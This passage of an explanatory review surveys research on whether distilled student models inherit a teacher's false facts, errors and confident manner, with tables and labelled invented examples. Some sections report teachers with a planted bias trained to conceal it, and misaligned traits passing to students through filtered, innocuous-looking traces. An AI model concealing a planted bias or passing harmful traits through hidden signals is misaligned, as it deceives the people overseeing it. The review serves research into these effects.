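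DeepSeek's students trained on text that their teacher wrote, but Li and colleagues report no run of the made-up ID experiment with that kind of training. A student trained this way learns to predict every token of the ID, so it would probably learn the ID exactly if it saw it in hundreds of examples. But the experiment doesn't show how many repetitions that would take, and a real teacher's false claim about an obscure person may occur only once.

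### Teaching facts and teaching skills

The training loss is computed the same way for true and false statements, so experiments on how well students learn new facts are also evidence about whether they learn false claims.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, created facts that no model could work out by reasoning. They generated 25 lookup tables, each assigning a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. A question named a table and two four-digit numbers, and the model had to look up each pair of digits in turn. For example, one table combines 1234 and 5678 into 9025. The prompt never showed the table, so the model had to answer from memory.

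Tang and Yang taught the starting model 20 of the tables and held back five. One teacher then learned the five missing tables. Another learned a new skill, working through calculations with branches, where a model has to retain one intermediate result while it computes another. They distilled each teacher into a copy of the starting model, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

The skill transferred to the students much better than the facts did. Averaged over four models, the students solved 79.1% of branching problems whose structure was new to them, against 0.7% for a control. They answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables.

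To find out why, Tang and Yang separately varied the direction of the KL divergence and the author of the training text. The table shows the percentage of questions about the new tables that two of the models answered correctly.

| Training text and measure | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's text, reverse KL | 10.95 | 32.95 |
| Student's text, forward KL | 54.10 | 94.10 |
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 54.05 | 93.00 |

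Switching to forward KL accounts for almost all of the difference, and who wrote the text hardly mattered. Because the tables are random, a "correct" answer is just the teacher's answer, so forward KL made these students copy most of the 500 entries in the five new tables.

The scoring makes the gap look wider than it is, since an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If errors fell independently on each digit, a score of 10.95% would mean that about 58% of the digits were right, and 54.10% would mean about 86%. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right, so the reverse-KL student had probably learned many of the new entries. This fits Li and colleagues' equations. A student that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits already gives the right one a probability of 0.1. If the teacher is 99% sure of that digit, reverse KL would push the student toward it about 70% as strongly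 as forward KL would.

A student's chance of giving the right name or year in answer to an obscure question can be far below 0.1, and in one test reverse KL did not teach the student such answers. Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about events of 2026, after the training cutoff of Qwen3-4B-Base. The starting model answered 11.25% correctly, and a teacher fine-tuned on the answers got 84.55%. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same questions, the student scored 9.64%. It showed no gain, and the drop of 13 questions is only about one standard error. In the same set-up, distillation from a teacher skilled at competition maths raised the student's maths score from 17.41% to 23.88%. Tang and Yang didn't test forward KL on the real questions.

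The students' failures on the random tables resemble those in the made-up ID experiment. Tang and Yang found that the reverse-KL student followed the teacher's step-by-step format perfectly but filled in wrong values, such as 0135 where the table gives 8135. That trace would look as competent as a correct one.

The lookup experiments used a single random seed, and their training data required the new entries far more often than ordinary distillation data would. According to the published settings, each of the 500 new entries was needed more than a thousand times during training. A false claim in a few of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would come up far less often, so the 54% and 94% results show what forward KL can do under favourable conditions.

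### Inherited errors in translation

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen, but a teacher's natural errors are rarer and more varied. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) studied such errors in translation models, where developers have long trained small models on the output of large ones. They trained a large teacher on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, depending on the languages, and had it translate all the source sentences. A smaller student learned from those translations, while a baseline model of the student's size learned from the original human translations.

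The student translated better than the baseline, but it also failed badly more often:

- It had memorised 57% more of the original translations, counting only cases in which it wrote the full translation after seeing at most three quarters of the sentence.
- It produced 31% more translations that loop on the same phrase, though the increase varied widely and did not appear for Polish to English.
- It gave the same detached translation for many different sentences 13.8% more often than the baseline, although less often than the teacher.

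Dankers and Raunak call the last two failures hallucinations, but they don't mean false factual claims. The first failure is surprising because the student had seen only the 18.4% of the original translations that the teacher reproduced word for word. Training on the teacher's text thus gave the student some of what the teacher had memorised.

The student also memorised text that the teacher had written, which made up 59% of its memorised examples. One source sentence mentioned the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic and ended with the name of a website, AmarillasLatinas.net. The teacher translated it correctly. When given only the opening words, the student still added the website, but the teacher did not. A student can therefore learn to produce a falsehood from accurate teacher text, and checking that text would not reveal the problem.

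Students barely copied the translations the teacher was least confident about. The same effect might limit how much reasoning models copy false facts. A teacher that is guessing at a date tends to give a different date each time, so its samples don't repeat any one false claim. Students would be more likely to copy errors that the teacher makes consistently. Applying this result to reasoning models is an inference, because the models in this study were small and only translated.

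Dankers and Raunak also tried to repair the teacher before distillation by briefly fine-tuning it on 500,000 sentence pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. On average, its students then produced 59% fewer looping translations and 24% fewer memorised ones, with little change in quality.

### Claims that are missing from the traces

A reasoning model can pick up a teacher's false claim directly from the teacher's traces, which DeepSeek filtered mainly by their final answers. If the teacher's error never appears in the training text, the student has nothing to imitate. In that case, a student that makes the same mistake most likely learned it in earlier training or reached it by the same guess.

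Two studies of maths suggest that students often learn a teacher's procedure without copying its exact results. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares students trained on traces with correct final answers to students trained on traces with incorrect ones. With Gemma3-12B as the teacher, the maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1 to 38.5 on the correct traces and to 38.4 on the incorrect ones. With a different teacher, the scores were 46.5 on correct traces and 44.4 on incorrect ones. Training on incorrect answers therefore made little difference to the scores, though they don't show whether the students repeated any particular wrong answer.

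*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a student that closely followed its teacher's steps on a word problem but introduced its own error, calculating 28 × 4 as 56. This is one of three examples the paper selected, so it illustrates that students can make new errors but doesn't show how often this happens.

A teacher's errors may also pass to a student in a way that doesn't depend on what the text says. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the required format. A copy of the same model trained on those sequences chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

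They found the same effect with reasoning traces. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, wrote traces for school maths problems. The researchers discarded any trace with a wrong answer or a sign of harmful intent. A student trained on the rest gave harmful responses to about 8% of neutral questions, against under 1% for the controls. It also gave more false answers on TruthfulQA. The increase in false answers on that test was 2% for a student trained on the harmful teacher's numbers.

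The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same model. Cloud and colleagues prove that if they begin with identical parameters, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text also moves the student in the direction the teacher moved when it acquired the trait. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 didn't pass them to its smaller versions.

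This rules out the route for most of the distilled models whose scores have fallen. DeepSeek's students started from Qwen and Llama models, while their teacher started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Qwen3-14B and its larger teachers have different numbers of parameters, so they can't share a starting point either. The condition does hold for DeepSeek-R1 itself, a full-pipeline model, because DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on samples from an intermediate model that also started from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

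In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is general even when the starting models match. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged. In the open models they tested, transfer was strongest with additions of moderate size and vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and about 13% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same cause.

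Researchers have shown hidden transfer only for broad tendencies, such as a favourite animal or a raised rate of falsehoods. Cloud and colleagues leave open which traits can transfer this way, and they didn't test whether a student can learn a specific false fact from text that never mentions it.

### Comparing wrong answers

The most direct evidence on copying would come from comparing the students' wrong answers with the teacher's. If DeepSeek's students copied its false claims, they should often give the same wrong answers as the teacher, and more often than their starting models did. No published study seems to have made this comparison for factual questions with an unrelated model as a control.

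The nearest published result concerns chemistry. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares a distilled student of 8 billion parameters with its teacher, Kimi K3, on 5,000 reactions. Both models failed on 1,363 of them, compared with about 1,217 expected if their failures were unrelated. Their agreement on which reactions they solved was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a student of 27 billion parameters, it was 0.26. So the students did not simply reproduce their teacher's pattern of success and failure. But the counts don't show whether student and teacher gave the same wrong answers when both failed. There is also no agreement figure for the students before distillation, so even this small agreement might predate it.

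A proper test would use factual questions to which the teacher gives the same wrong answer in most of its samples. Researchers would put these questions to the student, its starting model and an unrelated model of similar size, and count how often each gives the teacher's wrong answer. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 such questions.

| Invented example | Starting model | Student | Unrelated model |
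|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Same false answer as the teacher | 60 | 120 | 54 |
| Matches as a share of false answers | 10% | 15% | 9% |

The unrelated model never learned from the teacher, yet 9% of its false answers match the teacher's, because models tend to share popular misconceptions and obvious guesses. The starting model's rate is similar, at 10%. At 10%, the student's 800 false answers would include 80 matches. It has 120, so about 40 look copied, or 5% of its false answers. The excess is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

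In the example, the student gives 200 more false answers than its starting model, and answers that differ from the teacher's account for 140 of that increase. Copying would then be a real but minor cause. If 400 of the 800 had matched the teacher's, copying would be the main cause.

The student might also resemble large models in general, for instance by preferring famous names when it guesses. To rule this out, researchers could train a second copy of the starting model on another teacher's traces and check whether it also matches the first teacher's errors more often. They would also need to sample several answers to each question, since in Li and colleagues' experiments the Qwen3 student's most likely output was nearly always valid, even when it made its teacher's error in a fifth of its samples.

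If the researchers used an open dataset of DeepSeek-R1's traces, they could search it for each matching false answer. Answers that appear in the traces may have been copied directly, while the rest would need another explanation, such as a misconception that both models had picked up from the web.

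## Whether students copy a teacher's confidence

In the made-up ID experiment, a student learned to invent an ID where its teacher did, but it didn't learn the teacher's ID. Similarly, a student that imitates thousands of firmly worded sentences may learn the firm tone but supply its own facts.

A model's confidence can show in its wording, in how often its sampled answers agree, and in how rarely it abstains. These signs don't always match. For example, a model asked the same question several times may write "definitely" each time but give a different year. Researchers have measured different signs, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

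### An early result about style

The idea that imitation passes on a model's style more easily than its knowledge goes back to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of training text. Crowd workers rated the imitations' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in automatic tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their starting models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training text covered heavily. The researchers concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and that the style had helped hide the difference from the raters.

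This result is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns chat models that wrote no reasoning traces. It also leaves open whether the style itself did any harm, because a weak model gives many false answers in any style. To show that a copied style produces new ones, an experiment has to change the teacher's style and count the student's false answers.

### Teachers made hard to imitate

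Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, claim that teachers trained with rewards pass on their overconfidence, which then appears in the student as invented facts. Their main aim was to control how easily a student can learn from a teacher. They took two teachers, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, and trained them further by reinforcement learning. A response $s$ earned

$$r(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) + \eta\,\bigl[\log p_{\text{teacher}}(s) - \log p_{\text{small}}(s)\bigr],$$

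where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards success at the task and $p_{\text{small}}$ is the probability that a much smaller model of the same family gives to the response. A further penalty kept the teacher close to its original version. With $\eta = -1$, the teacher earned more for text that the small model found likely, which should make it easier to imitate. With $\eta = +1$, it earned more for text that the small model found unlikely.

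Zhan and colleagues call this procedure calibration, but it doesn't involve matching confidence to accuracy. They didn't measure the confidence of any teacher or student.

They then trained smaller students by on-policy distillation. The table shows the students' percentage accuracy on maths problems and three multiple-choice knowledge tests.

| Student | Teacher | Maths | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
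|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None (before distillation) | 41.3 | 68.9 | 34.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Original | 49.5 | 70.5 | 39.2 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Easy to imitate | 52.3 | 71.0 | 40.0 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hard to imitate | 16.5 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None (before distillation) | 52.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 50.2 | 74.0 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
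| Qwen3-1.7B | Easy to imitate | 61.5 | 79.2 | 54.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hard to imitate | 21.5 | 26.3 | 12.3 | 5.4 |

The hard-to-imitate teachers stayed about as accurate as before, but their students' scores collapsed on every test, including maths. These accuracy results were measured, whereas the claim about overconfidence comes from reading the students' outputs.

Zhan and colleagues studied questions that a student had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but got wrong afterwards. They sorted a first batch by hand and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find similar cases. They describe three kinds of failure, including fluent false answers, which were most common on knowledge questions. They hypothesize that reward training had taught the teachers to guess and that distillation passed this habit on to the students.

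Several of their results fit this explanation poorly. The easy-to-imitate teachers went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, yet their students improved. The students had also answered the selected questions correctly before distillation, so they probably weren't guessing to cover a gap in their knowledge. Distillation seems more likely to have disturbed what they already knew.

Zhan and colleagues point to a large gap between two scores as a sign of the fluent false answers. One score counts a question as correct if any of 16 attempts is right, and the other if the most common answer is right. But the gap was already large before distillation, and for Gemma-3-4B on MMLU-Pro it shrank from 37 points to 26. It never grew by more than one point in the five knowledge-test comparisons that can be made. The sixth isn't possible because the two published scores for Qwen3-1.7B on CommonsenseQA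 contradict each other. A large gap also means that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Yao and colleagues' calibration measure treats agreement between samples as confidence, so by that measure a large gap is a sign of low confidence.

Many of the failures may be missing answers rather than false ones. When Zhan and colleagues altered a teacher on maths alone, its Qwen student scored 0.5% on SuperGPQA, far below random guessing, so most of its responses probably contained no usable answer. The failed outputs they print all come from one maths problem about selling eggs. In these, students recheck a finished answer, repeat a phrase or list equations without end. The altered teachers often rechecked and digressed too, so the students may have copied and exaggerated the teachers' hesitation.

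On-policy distillation could also make a student surer of its own mistakes, because the teacher scores text that the student wrote. Zhan and colleagues compared how heavily unaltered teachers penalised right and wrong traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for the same question. On SuperGPQA, the 8-billion-parameter teacher penalised the wrong trace less on 60% of questions, and the 32-billion-parameter teacher did so on 66%. On the easier CommonsenseQA, the figures were 37% and 32%. The penalty is summed over all the tokens, so differences in length may explain part of this, but training on it could still strengthen false answers.

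### An unsure teacher can produce a confident student

A student may become overconfident even if its teacher is not. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained copies of DistilGPT2 on a larger model's answers to biomedical questions, using one sampled answer from GPT-2 per question. To measure how varied a model's answers were, they converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured the distances between the vectors. The students' answers were closer in meaning to one another than the teacher's were.

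Suppose a teacher gives 1871, 1874 and 1880 equally often when asked for a birth year. A student that sees only one of these answers may learn to give that year every time. Other students, trained on other samples, would be just as sure of a different year. Cui and Pei express this with entropy, $H$, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread out:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \le H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \le H(p_T).$$

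The left side is the average entropy of a single student. The middle is the entropy of all possible students' answers pooled together, which can't be lower than the average. The last step assumes that the pooled answers are no more varied than the teacher's. Cui and Pei checked this using the spread of the vectors, and it held for at least 99.96% of questions. In the example, each student has an entropy of 0, while the pool and the teacher both have an entropy of $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

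A developer can avoid this by giving the student many samples for each question, which show how much the teacher's answers differ. DeepSeek sampled its model several times per question but kept only the correct answers. If the model named the right year in three attempts out of ten, the filter would have left three traces that agree. The student would not be trained on the other seven, so the only sign of the teacher's uncertainty would be any doubts written in the three remaining traces.

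Further measurements by Cui and Pei suggest that the students took little of their uncertainty from the teacher. Raising the temperature at which the teacher wrote the training answers from 0.5 to 2.0 made its answers far more random, but the average distance between a student's answers rose only from 0.666 to 0.686. The student's answers also didn't reliably vary most on the questions where the teacher's did. At a temperature of 1.2, the teacher's variability explained about 7% of the differences in the student's variability between questions, rising to 14% with five teacher answers per question. It explained 15% for a student that had trained on the reference answers and never seen the teacher's.

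However, the students were not overconfident by every comparison. Their answers varied more than those of the student trained on reference answers (0.678 against 0.505). When Cui and Pei trained 20 students on one fixed set of teacher outputs, the students' answers were slightly more varied than the teacher's. The measure is a crude guide to factual confidence, since two sentences that differ only in a date have nearly the same meaning vector. Cui and Pei report less hallucination when students saw several teacher answers, but they inferred this from the answers' greater similarity to the references and did not count false answers. Both models are very small by current standards.

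Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that training towards a single "correct" next token, as written-trace distillation does, leads to hallucination by making models overconfident. If a text continues with "physics", the loss penalises "maths" even when it would have been equally good. They added a second loss that matched the student's probabilities to a teacher's. At the best settings, the share of summaries that Vectara's detector classified as consistent with the source article rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points on one set of news articles and by 0.2 to 1.4 on another. Those gains are similar to or smaller than the variation between training runs, and they concern summaries, where the source article supplies the facts.

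The choice between forward and reverse KL may also affect confidence. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) compared the two on arithmetic puzzles. Among students that trained on their own text, the two measures gave about equal results with one attempt per puzzle, but forward-KL students solved more puzzles with ten attempts, so the reverse-KL students were probably giving less varied answers. If the same happens with factual questions, reverse KL could make a student repeat one wrong answer more consistently. That would fit the worsened calibration of Qwen3-14B, whose training ended with on-policy distillation, but nobody has isolated the cause.

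### Manner that passes through correct answers

These results show that a student can become confident by itself, but they don't rule out copying. Experiments on other behaviours show that a student can pick up a teacher's behaviour from text that is correct and unrelated to that behaviour.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B towards opposite attitudes to risk. In workplace test scenarios where reaching a goal might hurt someone, the original model avoided harm 51% of the time, the harm-accepting version 25% and the harm-avoiding version 56%. Both trained versions then answered the same science and technical questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and one correct answer from each version, so the two sets of training text had the same questions and only correct answers.

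They fine-tuned students from other model families on these answers. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 31% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 52%. The paired students scored within two points of each other on new science questions, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the difference.

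Part of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the other teacher would have picked a different one. When Tang and Yen left those tokens out of the loss, the gap between the students fell from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and the students' willingness to answer harmful requests did not change consistently.

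Cloud and colleagues found hidden transfer mainly between models that shared a starting point, whereas these students came from different model families than their teacher. Tang and Yen didn't test whether students also pick up a tendency to sound sure, but if an attitude to risk can pass through correct science answers, that tendency might too, and word choice is a more obvious way to carry it.

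A student may also take on only part of a teacher's behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used teachers that had a planted habit, such as a bias in political discussions, and had learned to conceal it. When asked directly, students trained on the teachers' ordinary chat answers admitted to the habit in 65% of responses at their peak, compared with 22% for the teachers. The students seem to have acquired the habit more readily than the concealment. The increase in admissions was much smaller in students that didn't share the teacher's starting model.

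How much of a teacher's manner reaches the student also depends on the training method. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and checked whether its students then answered in Spanish. Almost all of them did, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL, which mostly kept to English. Students trained on their own text with forward KL, or on the teacher's text with reverse KL, still answered in Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once a student has begun in English, even a teacher told to use Spanish gives English continuations a reasonable probability, and reverse KL lets the student keep producing those.

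DeepSeek's students trained on their teacher's text with the equivalent of forward KL, one of the combinations under which students picked up the Spanish almost completely. By analogy, they would have picked up the teacher's tone easily. The analogy is loose, because a change of language is much more noticeable than a change of tone and the students in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The exception, scoring the students' own text with reverse KL, doesn't guarantee protection either. Tang and Yen had their teachers do this and still found a gap of 7 to 9 points in harm avoidance.

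### Telling inherited confidence from the student's own

Tang and Yen's design could settle whether students copy a teacher's confidence if the two teachers differed in confidence. Researchers would train one copy of a teacher to voice doubts and another to sound sure, and keep only questions that both answer correctly. The two sets of traces would also need to contain the same facts and be about equally long, since hesitant traces tend to be longer. Copies of one starting model would each learn from one set and then be asked about facts they don't know.

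| False answers to 1,000 unfamiliar questions | Starting model | Student of the hesitant teacher | Student of the assertive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| If students copy the teacher's manner | 600 | 500 | 700 |
| If students become overconfident by themselves | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| If both happen | 600 | 700 | 900 |

In the last row, fine-tuning adds 200 false answers regardless of the teacher's manner, which then raises or lowers the total by 100. Training another copy of the starting model on its own correct traces would show how much of the 200 occurs without a teacher. Researchers would have to count abstentions and sample each question several times at the same temperature, because a student might copy the assertive wording without giving more consistent answers.

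A student could also copy its teacher's confidence on individual questions. Researchers could test this by checking whether the student's wrong answers are more consistent on questions where the teacher's answers are consistent. The starting model would need the same check, since some questions produce consistent answers from almost any model.

None of these studies varied a teacher's confidence and then counted its students' false answers to factual questions. Zhan and colleagues did not compare a confident teacher with a hesitant one. Cui and Pei came closest by varying how random the teacher's biomedical answers were, which hardly affected the students' variability, but they did not count false answers. Ren and colleagues found that their student abstained less and gave more false answers after imitating DeepSeek-R1's correct traces. But they used only one teacher for this, so the student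 could have copied DeepSeek-R1's readiness to answer or become readier to answer because it was trained only on correct answers.

Even if students copy a teacher's confidence, a well-calibrated teacher might not prevent hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues could train a model to abstain because they first identified the facts it didn't know, but a teacher's text reflects only what the teacher is unsure of. A large model that hedges when it should will still confidently state many facts that a small student has never learned.
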